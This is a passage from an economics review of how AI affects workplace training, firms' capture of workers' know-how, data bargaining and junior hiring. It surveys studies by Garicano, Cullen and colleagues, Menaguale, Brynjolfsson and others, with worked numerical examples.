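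The model doesn't predict which outcome will occur. The trap depends on technology that can do all the workers' tasks. Friebel and colleagues expect a shortage of seniors to bring junior jobs back because only people can do the work that is left. In the trap, a shortage of seniors doesn't create junior jobs, because AI already does the work juniors would do.

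## The view that AI changes which skills workers can take to another employer

Under Becker's rule, workers pay for general skills and firms help pay for specific ones. AI can change which skills are general and which are specific. A firm that trains an AI system on its workers' records keeps part of their know-how when they leave. A worker who masters an AI tool that thousands of firms buy can take that skill to any of them, though it is worth little at a firm that uses a different tool.

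### How know-how passes into a firm's AI

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows a customer-support worker who corrects an AI assistant. She replaces its unsuitable draft with a reply that grants an approved exception for hardship, and the system logs both versions. A quality team turns her reply into an example answer that the assistant can look up in similar cases. The firm then uses both versions to tune the assistant and, later, its successor. When she leaves, she still knows how to handle such cases, but the firm no longer needs her to handle them.

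The example is hypothetical, but AI can learn tacit knowledge like this. In the customer-support study that Garicano cites, the assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations. Workers probably have much more knowledge that AI could learn. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed American workers for *Labor as Capital*. More than 80 per cent said they knew things about dealing with clients and managing projects that their employer's documents and training materials left out, though people may overestimate how much only they know. Many firms already have the means to record such knowledge. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which about 90 per cent of American firms monitored their workers in some way and 75 per cent collected data by doing so. Of the firms that collected data, 90 per cent gave workers no way to opt out.

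A worker who changes jobs can also lose some of her methods. She used to take them with her, in her head and in her own notes, but if she has built them into prompts, worked examples and an assistant's memory, they stay on her employer's system. Suppose she produces $80,000 a year using general skills, but $10,000 of that depends on what she has stored there. Another firm would get only $70,000 a year from her until she had rebuilt it, so her employer can pay her less than $80,000 without losing her. Her general skill has become partly firm-specific, which gives the firm more reason to pay for her training and makes it harder for rivals to poach her.

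How much a worker could take with her depends on where the knowledge is stored. Ekelhart and colleagues think that firms could often export prompts and templates after removing clients' names. An assistant's memory and logs are harder to separate, because they mix her judgement with confidential details. Once a firm has trained a model on many people's records, nobody can reliably extract or delete one person's contribution.

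### Why workers might hold back what they know

Cullen and colleagues model a firm and its workers over two periods. In the first, the workers reveal what they know by using it, and the firm trains an AI on the records. In the second, the firm bargains with each worker again, but now it could fall back on the AI if they failed to agree. Let θ be what a worker can produce, α what the AI could produce in her place, and γ the share of the gains that she wins by bargaining. Her pay in the second period is

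w₂ = γ(θ − α), or zero if the AI produces more than she does

If she produces 80 and the two sides split the gains equally, she earns 40 without AI. If an AI trained on her records could produce 50 without her, she earns 15, half of the remaining 30.

The result depends on two limits to contracts. The firm doesn't know what its workers know, so it can't write a contract that requires them to reveal it. Neither side can commit in the first period to a payment in the second. If the firm could guarantee her 40, she would have no reason to fear the AI.

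Without that guarantee, she may hide some of what she knows by avoiding documentation or keeping conversations off monitored channels. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether her colleagues do the same, so a pattern of everyone hiding knowledge can persist, and so can one of everyone revealing it. Suppose there are three equally skilled workers, and the AI is as good as the best record it learns from. Each worker can hide half of her knowledge at a personal cost of 10. If all three do, the AI produces only 25 and each later earns 27.5 instead of 15. None of them gains by stopping alone, since she would save 10 but lose 12.5 in later earnings. If the other two reveal everything, however, the third gains nothing by hiding, so she reveals everything too.

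The firm also loses when workers hide knowledge, because they produce less while they hide it. In Cullen and colleagues' most extreme case, a worker loses nothing by hiding knowledge. Workers then reveal nothing and produce nothing in the first period, so the AI has nothing to learn, and the firm and every worker end up worse off than if the technology didn't exist. The firm would gain by promising not to train AI on its workers' records, if the workers could trust the promise.

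Some evidence suggests that people hold back when they know their work can be used to train AI. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment in the March 2026 version of *Labor as Capital* with 971 people who take paid online surveys. Half of them, chosen at random, watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including the participants' own survey answers. The others watched a similar video that left this out. The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Those who had seen the explanation were more likely to refuse (41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of the others) and less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing pay.

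The participants gave up real money, which makes the result more convincing than answers about what they intended to do. But survey answers are very different from expertise built up over a career, and the size of the effect is uncertain. In the September 2025 draft, which had 1,039 participants and a different offer, a similar video reduced participants' willingness to share their survey data by only about 3 per cent.

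Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used material closer to real work in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*. They gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a discount or handling a complaint about a manager. Each participant then decided whether the organisation could reuse the resulting material, with the users randomly assigned to be either AI systems or human colleagues. Participants were less willing to allow reuse when the users were AI systems, and they worried about losing control and being replaced. The sample was small, and nobody's job was at stake.

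A worker may also have a reason to improve the AI that could replace her. In the model in *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025), the firm sees whether the work turned out well but not how hard she tried, so it pays a bonus for good results. The bonus has to be at least c/(π₁ − π₀), where c is the value she places on avoiding the effort, π₁ is the chance of a good result with that effort, and π₀ is the chance if she leaves everything to the AI.

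Suppose the effort costs her 10 and a good result is worth 120 more to the firm than a bad one. The table shows what happens as she trains the AI.

| Chance of a good result: AI alone | With her effort | Bonus needed | Her expected gain after effort | What her effort adds for the firm | Firm's expected bonus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 25 | 10 | 48 | 20 |
| 60% | 90% | 33 | 20 | 36 | 30 |
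| 70% | 90% | 50 | 0, because the firm stops paying for her effort | 24 | 45 |

At first the worker gains from training the AI. As the AI gets better at working alone, a good result becomes weaker evidence that she tried, so the firm has to pay a larger bonus to make her effort worthwhile. Eventually the bonus costs more than her effort adds, and the firm uses the AI alone. A worker who foresees this stops training the AI in time, but one who doesn't may continue until she has trained her replacement. Wu and Sundararajan find that workers are most likely to train their replacements where training the AI brings the largest immediate gains, because those gains tempt them to continue.

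### Selling records separately or jointly

US law generally leaves employers in control of the records that work produces. In the September 2025 draft of *Labor as Capital*, participants most often favoured a rule that let each worker sell her own data or refuse to. In the model, this rule removes the reason to hide knowledge, because a worker who can withdraw her records doesn't weaken her own position by revealing more, although she does weaken everyone else's.

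If the same three workers, who each produce 80, have revealed everything, the firm can train an equally good AI on the records of any two. It loses nothing if one worker refuses to sell her data, so it has no reason to pay her for it, whichever of the three she is. The table shows what each worker earns in the second period if the two sides split the gains equally.

| Who controls the records | Pay if the AI alone produces 50 | Pay if the AI alone produces 100 |
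|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train AI on them | 40 | 40 |
| The firm | 15 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 15 | 0 |
| The workers jointly | 40 | 50 |

When the workers bargain jointly, the firm can't play them off against each other, because if talks fail it has neither the workers nor an AI trained on their records. In the last column, the AI raises output from 80 to 100 in each of the three jobs. The workers receive half of the 300 total, or 50 each, so they share in the gain.

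In this example, the three workers' records are perfect substitutes, which is the worst case for workers selling their records separately. If the AI would produce 50 with one worker's records but only 45 without them, she could earn 17.5 instead of 15. A specialist whose records nobody else could match would earn even more.

Joint bargaining is more complicated in practice. By the time talks fail, the firm may already have trained its AI, and the workers' threat is weak unless they can make the firm stop using the system. They would also have to agree on how to divide the money, although some workers' records are worth much more than others'. Unions have begun to negotiate over the use of such records to train AI. In 2023 the American screen actors' union won contract terms that bar studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent. The conclusion about which arrangement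 would leave workers better off comes only from the model, because the survey measured which one they preferred.

### What happens to shared investment in specific skills

This model has no other employer for workers to move to, so it fits firm-specific knowledge better than general skills. In the running example of a specific skill, training raises a worker's output from 60 to 80 and costs 20, which she and the firm split equally.

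Now suppose an AI trained on her records lets an untrained replacement produce 75. The replacement costs 60, which is what other firms pay, and brings the firm a profit of 15. The trained worker adds only 5 to what the firm could get without her. If they split that 5 equally, she earns 62.5.

| | Without AI | With AI that retains 15 of the extra 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in the training year | 50 | 57.5 |
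| Pay afterwards | 70 | 62.5 |
| Firm's share of the training cost | 10 | 17.5 |
| Worker's share of the training cost | 10 | 2.5 |
| Firm's loss if she quits after training | 10 | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that she foresees this. She will give up only 2.5 during training, because that is all she will get back. The firm can pay the rest, since most of its return no longer depends on her staying. A worker who didn't foresee it would accept a wage of 50 during training, expecting 70 afterwards, but would get only 62.5. This is the hold-up problem again, but the firm is in a stronger position because it has a replacement ready.

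Becker expected specific skills to reduce quits and layoffs. In this case both become more likely, because the worker and the firm each lose less if she leaves. The firm also has little reason to train the next recruit, since spending another 20 on training would now add only 5 to output. Skipping the training saves money as long as the work stays the same. But when the firm's products or customers change, its AI will need new records from people who understand the new work, and workers will have had little reason to build that understanding.

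For general skills, the same process could lead a firm to train more. In Becker's market, a firm that pays 20 to teach a worker a general skill can't recover the money. But suppose the firm's AI learns from records of her work and lets each untrained recruit produce 65 instead of 60. Other firms don't have the AI, so they still offer those recruits 60. The firm can match that offer and gain 5 on each recruit, so with four recruits it recovers its 20 in a year, even if a rival has hired the worker it trained. This advantage lasts only until rivals have an equally good AI, and for widely used skills they may be able to buy one.

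These effects on training are theoretical. The experiments show that some people will protect their data, but not that firms with such AI pay a different share of training costs.

### Skill in a tool that many firms use

Skill in a widely sold tool raises a worker's output at every firm that uses the tool, so for those firms it is a general skill. An employer who pays for the training may lose the worker to another of those firms. But the tool's supplier can profit from training her whichever of them she works for, because both employers are its customers.

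Menaguale (2025), in *Stellar Skills*, models this case. Firms choose among several technologies, each of which needs its own equipment and workers with matching skills. Each worker chooses one technology and gives up paid time to learn it. Each technology has a single supplier, which rents out the equipment and can pay a fixed cost to make learning easier. If it does, more workers learn its technology, and their wages fall. Lower wages make the technology cheaper to use, so more firms adopt it and the supplier rents out more equipment.

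In Menaguale's calibration, a 1 per cent fall in the matching workers' wage raises demand for the equipment by about 12 per cent, because demand varies with that wage raised to the power of about −11. This assumes that the supplier's price and conditions in the wider economy stay the same. The most productive suppliers and those that can charge well above cost gain most from extra users and are the first to pay for training. Stronger competition between suppliers can therefore reduce training even as it lowers prices.

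Carmakers behave much as the model suggests. General Motors works with more than 50 American community colleges to train technicians on its vehicles and diagnostic tools, and many technicians who learn a carmaker's systems later work at independent repair shops. Menaguale's main evidence comes from Google's release of TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning models, in November 2015. Anyone could use and study the software free of charge. It could run on other companies' computers, but Google's cloud service had chips designed for it. Within a few years, employers in every broad industry were advertising for people who knew TensorFlow. Menaguale estimates that employers' adoption of Google's cloud rose by 51 per cent.

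The pay premium for the related skills fell. Before the release, job advertisements that asked for skill in Google's cloud offered about $24,005 a year more than similar ones that didn't. Afterwards the premium was about $3,869, which is 84 per cent lower. These estimates have wide margins of error, and they allow for separate time trends before and after the release, so they aren't simple averages of pay in the two periods. Google's cloud may also have been growing for other reasons. Still, the spread of the skill across employers and the fall in its premium are both what one would expect when a supplier makes a skill easier to learn. Menaguale's account therefore has evidence on training and pay that the theory of captured know-how lacks, though that evidence predates generative AI.

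AI companies now offer a lot of free training. OpenAI launched a course inside ChatGPT in December 2025 and aims to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. Chaya Nayak, testifying for the company before a US House committee, described its full certification as a way to show employers that a person can apply AI in real work. A credential that many employers recognise makes a skill easier to take elsewhere. Gevelber (2026), in *10 states team up with Google on free AI training*, announced courses and career certificates through local libraries and colleges. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft are also funding a non-profit to retrain American workers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *RAISE US*. Menaguale's mechanism explains this less easily, because the four companies compete and broad retraining needn't favour any one company's products. They may care as much about public goodwill.

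Even the courses an AI company offers on its own tools may help its competitors. People mostly instruct today's AI tools in ordinary language, whereas TensorFlow users had to learn that particular software. If someone who learns on ChatGPT can switch to Claude in an afternoon, OpenAI has paid for a skill that Anthropic can use. OpenAI then has the same problem as an employer whose trainees leave. AI tools also change quickly, so whoever pays to teach a skill specific to one tool has little time to earn the money back.

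### Common tools, private tools and the mix of skills

Unlike skill in a common tool, skill in an AI system that only one company uses is firm-specific, so the company has to pay for at least part of the training. No outside supplier gains from training the company's staff. The effect can also extend to workers' other skills, because AI changes how much a firm needs them.

Lazear's skill-weights model, in which firms use the same general skills in different proportions, makes this easy to calculate. The worker in the earlier example has 90 units of one skill and 40 of another, here called tax and programming, and could work at either of two firms.

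Suppose both firms buy the same AI tool, which does most of the programming. Both now depend mainly on knowledge of tax. The first firm's weight on tax rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the second's rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose instead each firm builds a system from its own records, and the first firm's system does most of the programming while the second's does most of the tax work. The first firm's weight on tax still rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but the second's falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

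| | Weights on tax | Output at the first firm | Output at the second firm | Loss from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.8 and 0.4 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Common tool | 0.9 and 0.8 | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| Private tools | 0.9 and 0.2 | 85 | 50 | 35 |

With the common tool, she can move between employers almost freely. Her employer can't keep her if it pays her much less than she produces, so it will hesitate to pay for her training. She has good reason to pay for it herself. If she has an 80 per cent chance of staying, one more unit of tax knowledge raises her expected output by 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88, nearly as much as the 0.9 it is worth to the first firm. With private tools, the figure is only 0.76, so she will learn less about tax than the first firm would like unless it shares the cost. It can afford to, because the second firm has little use for her.

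Being able to change employers doesn't guarantee good pay. A worker with the opposite strengths, 40 in tax and 90 in programming, would produce 70 at the second firm before AI. With the common tool, she would produce 50 there and 45 at the first firm. She could move between them with little loss of output, but only because neither firm now needs much of her programming skill.

The weights in both AI cases are invented, and the TensorFlow evidence doesn't test them. It shows that skill in one tool spread to many employers, which could have happened whether those employers' other needs were growing more alike or more different. Firms use private systems as well as common ones. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and found that many employers had deployed in-house AI models.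 But an in-house system may be a widely sold model connected to the firm's own documents. A worker who changed jobs would lose access to those documents, but could still use most of what she had learned about instructing the model and checking its answers.

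## Has AI reduced the hiring of juniors?

Accounts of how AI could disrupt training start with employers offering fewer junior jobs or changing the work in them. Garicano's argument depends on AI taking over the tasks that juniors did in exchange for training, and the simulations by Friebel and colleagues begin with a hiring freeze. Since 2022, employment of young Americans has weakened in the occupations where AI can do the most, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to this.

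A fall in junior hiring would not show that firms have less reason to train, even if AI caused all of it. A firm that needs half as many people for the same work will hire fewer beginners, but each may be as worth training as before. A firm with falling sales will also hire fewer. Steady hiring would not show that training is unaffected either, because in Ide's model hiring can hold steady while juniors learn from weaker mentors.

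### How researchers measure exposure

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI can do or speed up. A widely used measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, starts from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and counts as half if the model would need extra software to do so. If an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 8 count in full and 6 count as half, its exposure is (8 + 3)/20 = 0.55. Exposure is high for software developers and low for electricians.

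This measure captures what AI could do, but not whether firms use it or whether it replaces people. The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to measuring actual use by matching conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to O*NET tasks. It also separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with Claude.

The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues also date from the time of GPT-4. If today's much stronger models affect occupations that GPT-4 could not, some workers classed as "less exposed" in these comparisons are exposed too, and the gap between the groups understates the effect.

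### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

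Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110, from a base of 100). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

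The 19 per cent is a relative figure, and the share of jobs that young people lost was much smaller. The exposed occupations employed 57 per cent of the age group in 2022, so their decline removed about 6 per cent of the group's jobs. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of that loss, and total employment at these ages fell by 1.9 per cent. Some young people probably took less exposed jobs because they couldn't get exposed ones. They widen the gap both by being missing from the exposed occupations and by adding to employment in the others. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations, compared with 6 per cent overall.

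The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. The rate at which these workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did for other young workers.

The strongest sign that AI is involved is the difference between occupations where people hand tasks to it and those where they work with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by how much Claude's users do each, and by how much they use it in total. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. Working with AI had no significant association with growth at that age, but was associated with growth 2.4 points higher at ages 41 to 49. Young workers also fared worse in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind people can learn from textbooks and manuals. But that pattern is not statistically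 significant after controlling for education, because occupations that rely more on codified knowledge also tend to employ more people with degrees.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. They give three main reasons for caution.

Young workers' employment was already changing differently in the occupations most and least exposed to AI before ChatGPT. In the most exposed group, it rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of the fall only undid the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a reversal of that boom, since relative employment was back to its 2018–2019 level by late 2022 and kept falling for more than three years.

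Controlling for education changes the estimate more than any other control does. Among firms that ADP has observed since 2018, the most exposed group falls 18 points short of the least exposed, but only 9 points short after controlling for each occupation's share of graduates. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the shortfall drops from 19 points to a statistically insignificant 6. The smaller figures are better if something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI hurts graduates because it can do what universities teach, the control removes part of the effect being measured.

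National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the shortfall was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that 2-point gap could be due to chance. The sources agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They diverge in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows AI-exposed jobs growing much faster than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this difference. ADP's clients are also larger than average, and its fixed set of firms leaves out start-ups that may have hired some of the missing juniors.

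Other official data support the direction of the result. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US Census Bureau administrative records on employers and their workers. In the most exposed fifth of industry-state combinations, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a relative decline of roughly 12 or 13 per cent in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. The number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed in that survey, and the relative decline occurred because the comparison groups grew.

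### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure to AI is measured by occupation, so comparisons based on it can also reflect other changes in office work. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) instead compares firms, using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The May 2026 version covers about 281,000 American firms from 2015 to March 2025.

The study classes a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. A keyword search of 199 million advertisements found 603,000 that mention the technology, and a language model identified 132,000 of these as advertisements for integrators. They came from 10,433 firms, which make up 3.7 per cent of all firms in the study and 16 per cent of employment. The method misses firms whose staff use AI but which have never advertised for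 an integrator.

Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it was about 9 per cent lower at adopters, relative to the other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. The junior decline was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI and was largest for graduates of middle-ranked universities.

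Here too, less hiring explains the decline. Adopters hired four fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a reduction of about 80 per cent because they divide it by five, the average number of junior hires across all firms, most of which are small. Adopters hire about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so their own junior hiring fell by closer to 25 per cent.

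The content of junior jobs changed as well. In a sample of 1,000 firms, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for juniors than in those of other firms, though this result is only marginally significant. There was no such change for seniors. Tasks that used to belong to seniors did not move into junior advertisements, which they would have if firms were using AI to give beginners harder work. Research on software jobs that Rost and Stephany cite suggests that the junior roles that remained after ChatGPT's release required more experience, problem-solving and communication.

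The main objection is that adopters are unusual. They average 546 employees against 108 at other firms, employ more seniors, and are almost four times as likely to be in the information industry. Such firms might have cut junior hiring in 2023 even without AI, because they had over-hired in the pandemic or because interest rates rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, and allow for trends that affect juniors in each industry. They also find that earlier interest-rate surprises did not affect junior employment more at adopters than at other firms. These checks make the rival explanations less likely, though they can't exclude a shock that hit only juniors at this kind of firm.

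Junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, when most of them had not yet advertised for an integrator and the tools were much weaker than today's. This timing is hard to explain as simple automation. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms slowed hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, and preferred slower hiring to layoffs later. When they measure time from each firm's first advertisement for an integrator instead, the decline starts about two quarters afterwards and reaches 8 per cent after two years, which is easier to connect with adoption.

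In their model, firms need fewer juniors because AI does some junior tasks and speeds up the rest. The model leaves out training, though they list the loss of work that paid for it as another possible cause of the fall in junior jobs. Their results are therefore compatible with Garicano's argument but don't test it.

### Remote work as the rival explanation

The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the two separately, a two-standard-deviation rise in either exposure predicted that the junior share of new hires would be about 5 percentage points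 lower by 2025. When they included both in the same estimate, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

In the same study, firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer juniors in 2023 to 2025 than firms with a similar mix of occupations.

Remote work could discourage junior hiring precisely because it makes training less worthwhile. In Lambert and Schindler's model the value of a junior to the firm is

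V_J = (n + λV_S) / (r + λ + δ)

where n is what she produces in a year minus her wage and the value of the senior time she takes up, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, V_S is the value of a senior to the firm, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. The number of juniors a firm hires is proportional to V_J.

Suppose that a junior costs the firm $5,000 a year more than she produces, a senior is worth $100,000 to it, the interest rate is 5 per cent and 15 per cent of juniors leave each year. If 20 per cent of juniors become seniors each year, the value of a junior to the firm, V_J, is (−$5,000 + 0.20 × $100,000)/(0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20), or $37,500. If working from home halves the rate of learning, V_J falls to $16,700 and the firm hires less than half as many juniors. If supervising her remotely also takes $5,000 more of senior time a year, V_J falls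 to zero. AI that took over $15,000 a year of her routine work would also reduce V_J to zero, even if she learned as fast as before, so a fall in junior hiring does not by itself show whether remote work or AI caused it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation in the ADP data and found little support for it. Adjusting for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's own measure reduces the shortfall for young workers only from 18 points to 15. The shortfall also appears in AI-exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow Lambert and Schindler's method closely, AI exposure still predicts a falling junior share, so they attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in the data. The two teams also define juniors differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role. Neither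 has shown that the other's result is an error, and AI and remote work may both have contributed to the decline.

### Interest rates and a general hiring slowdown

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) challenges the ADP study on different grounds. According to a summary in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), it found that job advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since a peak in spring 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release and soon after American interest rates began to rise. An International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies, which Rost and Stephany also cite, found that advertisements in exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

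A general slowdown can hurt the young most even if firms treat all applicants alike. Suppose that in a normal year 40 of every 100 young workers are new hires, compared with 10 of every 100 older workers. If firms cut all hiring by a fifth and people leave at the usual rate, employment falls by 8 per cent among the young and 2 per cent among older workers. Job advertisements for the two groups would fall by the same proportion, but payroll data would show a larger fall in employment among the young.

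This explains why young workers in general have done badly, but it doesn't explain as well why those in exposed jobs have done worse than the rest. Exposed occupations might depend more on hiring people in their early twenties because many require a degree, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require one. Their estimate also barely changes when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, though that sensitivity is measured with data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

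### Graduate unemployment, Germany and Denmark

Unemployment among new graduates has risen, as one might expect if AI were closing the usual routes into work, but the job market has weakened for others too. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before. In a September 2026 study summarised by Rost and Stephany, the economists Robert Fairlie and J. Wu found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment relative to others.

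Their finding doesn't rule out a fall in junior hiring, because unemployment figures count only jobless people who are looking for work. A law graduate who takes a shop job counts as employed, and one who starts another degree counts as outside the workforce. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, which the San Francisco Fed has summarised, attributes the drop mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce. Layoffs and unemployed people's chances of finding a job mattered less.

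Germany's long economic slump makes any effect of AI hard to isolate. *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker, 2026) found no general fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI. Among people aged 20 to 29 the link between exposure and employment was negative, but Rost and Stephany report that it was statistically insignificant after allowing for remote work and the recession. Arntz and colleagues regard the recession as the main cause. IAB, the federal employment research institute that published the study, describes the link as small next to the effect of the weak economy but increasingly negative. In a 2025 survey of German employers cited in IWH's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), only 24 per cent used generative AI and 67 per cent had no plans to.

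Humlum and Vestergaard had better information on Danish workers' actual use of AI because they linked their surveys to administrative records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found little effect on earnings or hours. This is good evidence against large early effects on the average worker, but weaker evidence about juniors, since a small group's losses may not show up in an average and the study ends before the more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

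### What German managers would do

Rost and Stephany's experiment randomly varied which tasks each German manager read about, which avoids the problem of separating the effect of AI from everything else that happened after 2022. Some tasks were standardised, such as data maintenance, simple research and recurring customer enquiries, and others were complex, such as interpreting information and preparing individual recommendations. The questionnaire described both kinds as typical entry-level work.

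Managers who read about standardised tasks rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a junior at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Those who read about complex tasks rated it 0.54 points lower, at about 2.7. The difference was similar in large and small firms and did not depend significantly on how much AI the firm already used. The standardised tasks, which managers were more willing to give to AI, are the kind of routine work Garicano's argument is about.

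But 2.7 is close to the middle of the scale, so many managers would consider AI for the complex tasks too. The managers were also responding to a hypothetical need for more capacity, with no wage, no price for the AI and no applicants. About one in eight of the firms that Rost and Stephany contacted are in the sample, and managers may have been thinking of very different AI tools. We can't tell from their answers how many juniors they will hire, or whether they considered the cost of training.

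Managers whose firms faced weak demand were more likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring of juniors. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and was expected to fall again, 42 per cent of managers expected this, compared with 28.5 per cent among firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Firms under pressure may have more reason to save money with AI, or their managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Managers of growing firms were also more likely than those in the middle group to expect AI to change junior hiring, but they disagreed about whether it would increase or reduce it.

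### What is agreed and what is disputed

Few of these researchers see a general collapse of employment in occupations exposed to AI. The American studies of payrolls, LinkedIn profiles and government records all find that young people's position in these occupations has worsened relative to others since 2022, mostly because firms hired less. Lambert and Schindler accept that junior hiring has fallen and dispute only the cause.

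How much AI has contributed is still unclear. The estimated effect roughly halves in the ADP data with one reasonable control, and can disappear in the four-country data with another. Researchers also disagree about whether juniors have fared worse than seniors within exposed occupations, since employment records suggest they have but job advertisements mostly suggest they haven't. AI probably explains some of the American decline, because the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked, is widest where people hand tasks over to AI, and appears within firms that adopted the technology. Remote work could also explain part of this pattern, but it is less clear why it would produce a gap that is still widening in 2026.

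### Telling lost training incentives from weak demand

A slump alone can stop a firm from training. In the running example, a trainee could produce $60,000 and the firm broke even at a wage of $40,000, above the wage floor of $35,000. If prices fall by 10 per cent, she could produce only $54,000. Lessons now cost $7,200 in lost output and still cost $12,000 for the instructor, so the break-even wage falls to $34,800, below the floor, and the firm stops training. It starts again when prices recover, but a recovery won't be enough if AI has taken over half her work.

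Several measurements would separate the two explanations:

| What to measure | If firms have lost their reason to train | If demand is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring once sales recover | Stays low | Recovers |
| Hiring of people who are already trained | Holds up or rises | Falls too |
| Value of a junior's work compared with a senior's | Falls | Changes little |
| Firms whose trained workers often leave | Cut junior hiring most | Cut about as much as similar firms |

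The second row needs figures on hiring, because the number of seniors employed can mislead. Becker predicted that firms would keep workers with firm-specific skills in a slump, so an ordinary recession would also produce steady senior employment and fewer junior hires. In the ADP data, hiring rates have fallen at all ages since 2022, which looks more like weak demand, although they fell most for young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

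AI could also reduce junior hiring because firms need fewer people for the same work. Junior hiring would then stay low after a recovery, just as it would if training had become unprofitable, but firms would also hire fewer trained people per dollar of sales. The last row of the table is the most useful for telling these two explanations apart. A firm that keeps its trainees for years and pays them less than they produce can still recover the cost of training after AI has taken over the routine work. A firm whose trainees leave right after training can't, so its junior hiring should fall further, even if both firms use the same AI and have the same sales.

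None of these studies measures what a junior costs and produces. Germany's 1991 survey of apprenticeships measured both, and a similar survey that followed the same firms before and after they adopted AI would show whether the value of juniors' work had fallen relative to the cost of teaching them. Law and consulting firms already record how many hours each junior bills and how many hours seniors spend without billing. If those firms introduced AI in some offices before others, in an order unrelated to how busy each office was, their records could show whether junior hiring fell because there was no longer work for juniors to do or because nobody was still paying for the teaching.

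## Are entry-level wages falling, and is experience worth more?

Pay is some evidence of whether juniors can still exchange their work for training. In Becker's model, when AI makes beginners' work less valuable, they accept lower starting pay and firms keep training them. If starting pay can't fall far enough, because of a wage floor or because beginners can't borrow enough to live on, firms hire fewer of them.

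### What should happen to starting pay

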